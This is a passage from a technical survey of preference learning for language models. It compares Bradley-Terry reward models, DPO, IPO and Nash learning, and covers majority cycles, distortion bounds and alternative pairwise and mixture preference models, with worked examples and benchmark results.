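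$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this by rewriting the objective as −β D_KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*.

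For any two responses, the odds under the new policy are the old odds times e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. An error in the gap has the same exponential effect on the odds, so when the penalty is weak (small β), a small error in the reward can change the policy a lot.

#### A flat reward

In the Condorcet paradox, when each pair is compared equally often, all three rewards are equal. The exponential is then the same for every response, so the best policy is the reference model itself, whatever the value of β. This does little harm if the reference model gives the three responses equally often. But if it gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, people would prefer C to the policy's response 62% of the time, yet training on equal rewards would not make C more likely.

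If the compared pairs come from that lopsided reference model, the rewards are no longer equal. Most opponents are now A, which C beats, so the fit puts C 0.48 above A and B 0.48 below A. With β = 0.1, the new policy gives C 94% of the time. If the developer then collects fresh comparisons from this policy and refits, B gets the highest reward because it beats C, and in the following round A does. Each policy beats the one before it, so repeated rounds keep cycling through C, B and A.

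*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle produced by three camps of nearly equal size. The response with the highest reward changes when one particular camp goes from slightly smaller than the other two to slightly larger. A policy trained only to maximise reward would then switch from always giving one response to always giving another. The penalty makes this change smaller. With camps of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, the best and worst rewards are only about 0.06 apart, so at β = 0.1 training changes the odds between those two responses by a factor of 1.8.

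#### A reward in the wrong order

In the earlier colour example, three judges in five prefer blue to red, but the fitted rewards are 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. Starting from a reference model that gives each colour a third of the time, the best policy is:

| β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

At β = 0.1 the policy almost always gives red, and judges would prefer blue to its answer about 60% of the time. The damage is limited, because when the fit orders options by Borda score, the top option wins at least half of its comparisons against the responses in the data. It therefore can't be a response that most judges dislike compared with nearly all the others.

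### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by rearranging the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Lambert divides the derivation into two steps, and only the second uses Bradley-Terry.

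1. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

This follows from the penalty alone and holds for any reward.

2. Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and log Z cancels in the difference:

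$$P(y \text{ over } z) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}\right).$$

The developer can replace π* with the model being trained and minimise the ordinary logistic loss, with β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using rewards of this form loses no generality, because any reward differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt. Plackett-Luce would work too, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions either.

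DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes, Bradley-Terry gives the higher reward to the response the majority prefers. Training therefore has to raise that response's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the other response's. No policy can do this for every pair when the majority's preferences form a cycle.

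Azar and colleagues show in their Proposition 4 that even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, DPO's best policy is the one RLHF would reach with the best-fitting rewards, as long as those rewards are finite. In the colour example, DPO would also give red 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

### When near-certain preferences cancel the penalty

The condition that rewards are finite fails when everyone prefers response y to response z. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, so the best policy never gives z, however large the penalty coefficient β is. Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more certain.

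For example, if the reference model gives responses y and z equally often, and y beats z with probability q, then under an exact Bradley-Terry reward the odds of y over z in the best policy are (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). The second column of this table uses β = 5, a strong penalty.

| Win probability of y | Policy's probability of y, Bradley-Terry reward | Policy's probability of y, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 57% |
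| 99% | 71% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 86% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 61% |

This can occur even when the preferences are uncertain, because a few labels can make them look certain. If 80% of people prefer y, three randomly chosen judges will all choose y 51% of the time. With one label per pair, as in most reward datasets, every preference in the data looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model underfits. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Developers can stop DPO training early, but that replaces an explicit penalty with a choice about when to stop.

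#### Identity preference optimization

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. The reward of a response becomes its win probability against a random response from the data, which is the weighted Borda score itself. That number lies between 0 and 1, so training can never multiply the odds between two responses by more than e^(1/β). The resulting loss for a comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is

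$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If y_w always wins, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two log-ratios. IPO gives the gap a target, 1/(2β), and penalises overshooting it. The table uses β = 1.08 for IPO so that the two methods agree at 80%.

The experiments behind IPO were small. The policy was a list of three probabilities, and the researchers trained it for 18,000 steps on a handful of comparisons. When one option beat both others, DPO gave it a probability near 1 at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy under a strong penalty. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in language models.

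IPO fixes the infinite gaps but doesn't change the order. Red still has the higher Borda score in the colour example, so IPO favours it too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that IPO, DPO and RLHF are equivalent when there is no penalty.

#### What the losses leave free

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair but not the probability of either one. If the target ratio is 3 to 2, a policy that gives the two responses 60% and 40% of the time has the same loss as one that gives them 6% and 4% of the time. In the second case, the other 90% may go to a response that nobody compared. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and their proof that IPO has a single solution assumes that the comparisons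 cover every response the reference model can produce.

RLHF is less exposed, because the policy generates its own responses during training and the penalty applies to all of them. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO and IPO need data covering whatever any policy might write, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy writes. Raheja and Pochhi use this to explain why reinforcement learning did better than DPO in experiments where the comparisons lacked variety.

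Training IPO on comparisons from the current policy also changes its goal. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed that IPO then amounts to Nash learning, the search for a policy that no rival policy beats on average.

### Reward and win probability can disagree even when the model is exact

Maximising reward can produce a policy that people like less even when Bradley-Terry represents their preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example in Appendix A of their paper.

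Let A, B and C have strengths 1, 9 and 2, so their rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy is free to choose, always giving B is best by either measure. But suppose that the policy has to give A twice as often as B. Giving A two thirds of the time and B one third earns an average reward of 0.73, which is more than the 0.69 from always giving C. Yet people prefer C to that mixture with probability

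$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 50.5\%.$$

That is barely a majority, but other strengths give a larger one. With strengths of 1,000 for B and 9.9 for C, people prefer C to the mixture 61% of the time, even though the mixture still has the higher average reward, 2.30 against 2.29.

Maximizing average reward can favor a different model than maximizing win rate, because the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other, which has no upper limit. Raising a response's probability of beating a given rival from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 73%. An occasional brilliant answer can therefore make up for many poor ones in average reward, even though it can win only one comparison.

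A strong penalty can have nearly the same effect as a strict rule about A and B, so the example is less artificial than it looks. Munos and colleagues describe a policy that first decides whether to give C and otherwise chooses between A and B, with a heavy penalty for departing from a two-to-one ratio. The example shows that even a perfect fit doesn't settle what the policy should maximise. It doesn't show that win probability is the better goal, because if reward measured how much good a response does, the occasional brilliant answer might be worth a lower win probability.

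### The worst-case loss in average utility

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility users can lose when their tastes differ. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k, which the paper calls β, measures how consistent users' choices are. If a user picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 only 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

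The distortion of a method is the best average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns. A distortion of 3 means that users get, on average, a third of the utility they could have had. The bounds assume the worst possible population and unlimited comparisons, so they measure the loss from the method itself, without sampling error.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Take k = 4.6, and suppose that 19% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08, but no method can identify A as the best response from these comparisons.

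The S-shape of the logistic curve causes the loss. If win probability rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the average win probability would reveal the average difference. The curve flattens instead, so a strong preference counts for less than its size. The ratio of its slope at the centre to its average slope out to k is

$$D = \frac{k}{4\,(\sigma(k) - \tfrac{1}{2})} = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

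and no method can guarantee a distortion below D, which is 2.34 at k = 4.6. Asking each user more questions could help a method that links one person's answers together, but neither RLHF nor Nash learning does that.

| Method | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about k and k²/4 | Grows exponentially with k, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
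| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Best possible | About k/2 | About k/2 |

The entries are approximations for large k. The guarantee is worse when users are more consistent, because they make fewer of the errors that show how strongly they feel.

#### Why a penalty hurts the reward-based methods

The exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the policy can give. The construction in Gölz and colleagues has three responses. With k = 4.6, it might look like this:

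| | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose 98% of the responses in the comparison data are C, with 1% each for A and B. The fitted rewards for A and B then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with C. B wins slightly more of these than A does because a few users like it a lot, so B gets a higher reward, even though 70% of users prefer A to B.

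Without a penalty, the fit's wrong ordering of A and B wouldn't matter, because C has the highest reward and the policy would choose it. But if the reference model almost never gives C and splits its answers between A and B, the penalty for moving to C is too large, and the policy has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, and users get about a quarter of the utility they would have had from A. If users erred only once in 10,000 instead of once in 100, a similar example could reduce their utility by a factor of about 300.

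Nash learning avoids this because it uses the win probability between A and B directly. The policy it finds wins at least half the time against every policy that the penalty allows, including the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve departs from a straight line by at most the factor D, so the Nash policy must have at least 1/D of that highest average utility. For RLHF without a penalty, the proof of the bound has to go through the average opponent in the data and the factor applies twice, which gives D², or 5.5 at k = 4.6.

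The bounds are worst cases for a single prompt, and they assume that the policy can take any form. Nobody has measured the distortion of a real model. The exponential loss arises only when the comparison data differ greatly from the reference model's own output. Such data are plausible, since Rafailov and colleagues expect developers to reuse public datasets of other models' responses. They suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses to narrow the difference. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference model, and the worst case they know of is only about k.

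### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues give the most direct defence of ordinary reward models. They argue that a reward only needs to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency. They treat Bradley-Terry as one way of achieving this and propose a simpler one. Their method splits each comparison into two separate examples, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds then serve as the reward.

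They tested Bradley-Terry models and classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets from Anthropic, six levels of label noise and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Each reward model chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and an established reward model, used as the ground truth, scored the choice. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors implies that about 16% of labels go against the majority, so human data probably fall in the range where the classifiers did better.

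This is useful evidence about noise, but it is almost no evidence about misfit. The labels came from the same established reward model, with logistic noise added, so every simulated judge followed Bradley-Terry exactly and the true preferences could not contain a majority cycle. Surprisingly, the correct statistical model often performed worse than one that ignores which responses were compared with each other. Choosing the right model of the judge may matter less than how a method handles limited, noisy data.

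The theoretical guarantee is also hard to use. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels must be close to the true order, but the theorem requires agreement above 85%. With labels as noisy as the contractors', no model's agreement can exceed about 84% on average.

The Borda result also applies to the classifier. It learns how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with, so in the colour example it would also put red first. When the majority's preferences form a cycle, there is no true order to be consistent with. The sizes of the reward gaps also matter under the usual penalty, which Gölz and colleagues identify as a main difficulty in bounding RLHF's distortion.

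### Cleaning the data instead of changing the model

Another defence of Bradley-Terry is that bad labels do more harm than the wrong formula. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

The filtering had two stages. In the first, people checked labels using search engines and language models, and the results guided language models that labelled many more pairs, about a million in all. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and collected more like them. In the second stage, they ran the best of these reward models over tens of millions of further pairs. They kept the pairs where it gave the labelled winner a probability above 50%, and had language models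 judge the rest again, given similar human-checked examples. They also checked consistency with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data.

On seven benchmarks, the main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8%, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 75.2%. An experimental model that also used discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, scored 88.6%.

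Several side experiments suggest that the data made the difference:

- In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs failed to improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.
- Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3.
- People who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points. With written guidelines and tools for checking facts and code, the gain was 3.2.
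- Among reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter base model, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average than the original. Liu, Zeng and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other models.

The third result is the most informative. If better checking improves labels that much, a good share of the inconsistency in public data comes from labeling mistakes, and a more general preference model would only learn to reproduce them.

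But such a filter can also hide misfit. It flags labels that a single score can't explain, and some of those may reflect real disagreement. In the colour example, the fitted model gives blue only a 42% chance against red. The filter would accept every label that prefers red to blue and send every label that prefers blue to red for review, although the second group is the majority. Whether those labels were kept would depend on the language models that reviewed them. The gain from reversing discarded labels suggests that many were wrong, but we can't tell from the average score how many of the rest came from people with different tastes.

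#### What the benchmarks can't detect

Most reward-model benchmarks show the model pairs of responses and count how often it scores the accepted one higher. If each response appears in only one pair, the preferences cannot form a cycle, so a model that gives each response a single score can get every pair right. The same is true of tests that ask for the best of several responses and accept only one answer. These tests therefore cannot measure the advantage of a pairwise preference model, which can represent cycles.

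A single accepted answer also doesn't show how many people agreed with it. A reward model scores the same for matching 51% of judges as for matching 99%, and predicting the split earns it nothing, even though the split determines the reward gap and therefore how far the policy moves. The main Skywork model got its lowest score on the seven benchmarks, 77.3%, on one that uses real human preferences from open-ended conversations. Disagreement among people limits how high any model can score there, but without repeated labels nobody can tell how close 77.3% is to that limit.

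High scores don't guarantee a better policy either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the others did not consistently improve. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even inversely with the quality of the policies trained with the reward models and the responses those models selected.

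## What can represent preferences that run in circles, and at what cost?

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first response beats the second. It doesn't score each response separately, so it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better response, then training it further on people's choices.

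A pairwise model also depends less on which pairs judges compare. In the colour example, the fitted rewards changed order when judges compared red with blue more often. A pairwise model's best prediction for red against blue is the share of judges who prefer red, however often they compare the other colours. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that a developer could keep the same model and add data as the policy changes, but would have to refit a reward model. The pairwise model is fully independent of the choice of pairs only with unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

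A reward model scores 100 responses in 100 passes, but a pairwise model needs 4,950, one for each pair. A language model also reads one response before the other, so swapping them can change its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect without removing it. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results does remove it, but doubles the number of passes to 9,900. The result is a table of win probabilities with no ranking, so somebody still has to decide how to pick a response from it.

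A fully general model can also need more comparisons than Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry can predict the preference between A and C from comparisons of A with B and B with C. In a fully general model, those comparisons give no information about A against C unless the network finds a pattern in the text that carries over to that pair.

### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could represent cycles but still read each response only once. Their General Preference Model turns each response into a short list of numbers, a vector. In the simplest version response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of i over j are

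$$L_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping i and j changes the formula's sign, so the order of the responses can't affect the prediction. If b equals 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is Bradley-Terry with a as the reward.

To get rock-paper-scissors, place three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Then

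$$L_{AB} = 1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87,$$

and L_BC and L_CA also come to 0.87. Each response beats the next 70% of the time. Longer vectors make the preferences stronger, and a length of 2.3 gives 99%.

If each response is a unit vector in the plane, the log-odds that i beats j are the sine of the angle from i to j, so each response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. The responses form a ranking if their vectors all fit within one half of the circle, and a cycle if they surround the centre.

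Two numbers per response are enough to match the win probabilities among any three responses exactly, provided that no probability is 0 or 1. Larger sets of responses can need more. Zhang and colleagues prove that n numbers per response are always enough for n responses when n is even, though their trained models used between two and eight.

Unlike the formula, the trained version scales every vector to length 1 and multiplies the log-odds by a weight that depends on the prompt. With two numbers per response, it cannot exactly fit a Bradley-Terry model of three responses with different rewards, because the log-odds around the cycle sum to zero, as Bradley-Terry requires, only when two of the vectors coincide. It can get arbitrarily close by placing the vectors near one another and using a large weight.

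On artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, the General Preference Model got every comparison right, while Bradley-Terry scored between 50% and 63% on the four sets. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 67%. It came close to that limit on three of the four sets, although Zhang and colleagues liken its results to random guessing.

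They also found an advantage of 7.4 percentage points on RewardBench with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests separate pairs, which contain no cycles, so the gain must come from some other difference, perhaps the bounded scores or the weight that depends on the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 to test policies trained with the General Preference Model. In this benchmark, a language model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With the small preference model and an existing self-play method, three rounds of training gave a win rate of 45.6%, against 42.1% with Bradley-Terry rewards. After correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the General Preference Model fell behind, at 36.1% against 40.0%. The same reversal occurred in all four combinations of model size and training method. In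 each, the General Preference Model led to longer answers, which may account for the whole raw gain.

### Learning the score and the cycle separately

The two-number model can't represent a case where one answer is clearly the best and three mediocre ones beat each other in a circle. The three vectors of the cycle surround the origin, so wherever the best answer's vector is placed, at least one of them beats it. Four numbers per response can handle some such cases, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number, there are cycles that can't be represented together with an overall winner.

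Its remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, learns the score part and the circular part of the log-odds as separate outputs:

$$L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + \lambda\,(a_i b_j - b_i a_j).$$

Since the vectors have length 1, the second term can't exceed λ, so a large enough reward makes the best answer beat all the others, even if the vectors encode a cycle. The hybrid is a General Preference Model with two extra numbers per response, r and a constant. Its advantage is that it learns rankings easily.

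The researchers tested this on artificial sets of four responses in which one response beat the other three, and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% and then towards 100%. A model reaches 75% by getting the winner's three comparisons right and guessing the other three, so the models evidently learned the winner first and the cycle later. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response, and finished with higher accuracy.

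Results on ordinary benchmarks are much closer. The table gives accuracy for the best vector length tried:

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma, 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench | Llama, 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma, 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama, 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

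On the newer benchmark, the General Preference Model no longer leads Bradley-Terry with the larger base model. The hybrid's lead of about one point is hard to interpret because minor design choices change the score by a similar amount. With the longer vectors on Llama, two of the three stripped-down versions of the hybrid scored higher than the full one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasizes the test of equally good answers, where the hybrid on Llama got 76 of 102 items right (74.5%), one more than Bradley-Terry (73.5%).

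The two parts don't separate cleanly either. For the circular part to contain no score, the vectors have to average zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Write each vector as the average m plus a deviation u_i, and write × for the product a_i b_j − b_i a_j. Then

$$v_i \times v_j = (u_i \times m - u_j \times m) + u_i \times u_j.$$

The bracket is a difference between two scores, so the "cyclic" output includes part of each response's score. Measuring how much the preferences cycle requires subtracting the average first.

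The best policies in the paper came from a schedule that starts with only the score part and gradually adds the circular part. In round t, the score part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the circular part has weight 1 − 1/√t, so the circular part's weight is 0 in the first round and 0.42 in the third. With the small preference model, this schedule's policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while the policy trained with Bradley-Terry won 40.9%. This is weak evidence that cycles in the data were worth modelling, because the circular part never had its full weight.

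### Several rewards instead of one

A mixture model like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted gives each group of judges its own set of rewards. Such mixtures can represent majority cycles, and two groups are enough if one is noisier than the other. Suppose two groups each follow Bradley-Terry exactly but rank A, B and C in opposite orders. Careful judges, who make up 40% of the total, give them rewards of 6, 3 and 0, while the other 60% are hurried and give them 0, 1.2 and 2.4. Then, across all judges, A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52%, and C beats A 55%.

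No mixture of consistent orders can break the triangle inequality, so these models can represent disagreement between consistent judges but not every kind of inconsistency within one judge. Someone who regards such inconsistency as error may count this limit as an advantage.

Finding the groups is the harder problem. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Half the judges rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In a different population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If each judge ranks only two or three of the responses, the two populations produce identical data. In both, judges split evenly on A against B and on C against D, and only a ranking of all four shows whether the judges who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

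Rankings of m responses can't always identify k Plackett-Luce groups when m ≤ 2k − 1, a result Li and colleagues adapt from earlier work on voting. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't always identify even two groups. The fitted mixture may still predict win probabilities well, but its groups may not match any real ones.

One method lengthens each ranking by having a base language model write extra responses and placing them, in no particular order, below the ones that judges ranked. Groups of judges with similar preferences then provably become identifiable under certain conditions. But the proof concerns data in which any response could reach the top places, and in the training data the generated ones never do. The extra responses also contain no new judgements from people, so they can't by themselves reveal who agrees with whom.

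Li and colleagues tested the method with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Persona. From UltraFeedback, they chose prompts on which the four rating criteria gave different rankings, and they treated each criterion as a group. In Persona, they treated each of twelve demographic profiles as a group.

| Method | UltraFeedback: group found | UltraFeedback: pairs predicted | Persona: group found | Persona: pairs predicted |
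|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking models | – | 58–63% | – | 57–58% |
| Mixtures of Bradley-Terry | 27% | 58–61% | 18–20% | 50–53% |
| MoPLEx | 71% | 75% | 57% | 76% |

Guessing would find the right group about 25% of the time on UltraFeedback and 8% on Persona. On UltraFeedback, the share of pairs predicted correctly fell from 75% to 71% without the generated responses, to 72% when the rankings were split into pairs, and to 66% with a single reward. Having several rewards therefore contributed the most of the three.

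The method assigns a ranking to a group after seeing the ranking. A deployed model would have to work out a new user's group some other way or combine the groups' rewards, which again requires deciding how to weight them. A full mixture also needs k times as many passes as a single model. Li and colleagues cut memory use to as little as a third by computing a few scores exactly and estimating the rest from their gradients.

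### A distribution of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a range of possible scores, meant to cover the effects of hidden context. To predict a comparison, the model draws one score for each response independently, and the response with the higher score wins.

In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, so that

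$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so this version can depart from Bradley-Terry but can't produce a majority cycle. The other version is categorical. It fixes a set of evenly spaced scores and learns how likely each one is, so the distribution can take any shape.

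Once the shapes differ, independent scores can cycle. Non-transitive dice show how. Take three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

| Die | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A wins five of the nine equally likely combinations of A and B, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1 and its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B beats C and C beats A equally often, so each die beats the next 56% of the time. Adding 0.5 to every number on A gives it the highest average but changes none of these results, so A still loses to C more often than not.

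Independence limits how strong such a cycle can be. With three independent scores, at least one step has a win probability of at most 61.8%, so the categorical version can't reproduce the Condorcet paradox, where every step has a 67% win probability. The voters' scores in that example aren't independent, because a voter who puts A first always puts C last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used their method to detect disagreement by measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses' averages, rather than from the spread of each response's scores. In the normal version, this share was 0.89 for comparisons of helpfulness, 0.77 for comparisons of harmlessness, and 0.53 when the two were mixed with no indication of this in the model's input. The categorical version showed the same drop.

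They then ranked responses cautiously, by the score at the bottom 1% of each range. A harmful answer that follows instructions well has a high average but a very low bottom end. The table shows how this changed the results for models trained on the mixed data:

| Model and ranking | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
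| Normal, by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since ranking by average did worse than Bradley-Terry. The bottom 1% is again one number per response, so any cycle in the predictions is lost before the policy is trained. The method lets users choose how to combine conflicting criteria after seeing where they conflict.

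### What to optimise when nothing is best

In a majority cycle every response loses to another, so a developer who keeps the cycle needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues propose a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

One can read this as a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preferred response wins. If neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, which gives Nash learning its name. An equilibrium always exists if policies can choose responses at random.

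Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lotteries voting rule if indifferent judges choose by coin flip. The rule, which dates from the 1960s, picks the winner by a lottery with odds set so that a majority never prefers another lottery on average.

For three responses in a cycle, the solution takes a few lines. Let A beat B with probability ½ + x, B beat C with ½ + y, and C beat A with ½ + z. If the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win probability against a rival that always gives A is ½ − bx + cz. This must be at least ½, and so must the matching expressions for B and C. All three conditions can hold only as equalities:

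$$bx = cz, \qquad cy = ax, \qquad az = by.$$

The solution is a : b : c = y : z : x, so each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the Condorcet paradox the margins are equal, so each response gets a third. In the earlier profile, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, A gets 40%, B 20% and C 40%. If each pair were compared equally often, a fitted reward would put A first, and a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time.

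These shares don't measure popularity. If A's win probability against B rises from 70% to 90%, A's share falls from 40% to 29% and C's rises to 57%, because B, the response that usually beats C, has become a worse choice.

Developers would normally keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ over } \pi)/\tau},$$

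where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the Condorcet paradox with a reference model that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A flat reward left this policy unchanged. With τ = 0.1, the Nash solution moves it to 63% A, 7% B and 30% C.

#### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, if there are no exact ties, the Nash solution is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. If the Nash solution always gives the same response, that response must win at least half the time against every rival. Without ties, it therefore beats each of them and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the policy that always gives the winner, so it cannot be the Nash solution.

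A cycle among responses below a Condorcet winner therefore does not change the solution. In one example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them in 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons, so the solution is always the fourth. When there is no Condorcet winner, the solution puts all its weight on the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group, though some members of the group may get none.

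Maura-Rivero and colleagues used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train a 2-billion-parameter model to name a favourite colour. With the preferences in the colour example, the model learned to answer red under ordinary RLHF and blue under a self-play method. Without green in the data, it learned to answer blue under both. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained by RLHF always named green, even though the preferences supported green no more than the other colours. These results confirm the theory for one-word answers.

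The theorem limits Liu and colleagues' claim that Nash learning is a way to preserve minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the policy without a penalty always gives that response, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect on its output. In the colour example, the answer is always blue, although two in five judges rank it last.

### Is it harder to train?

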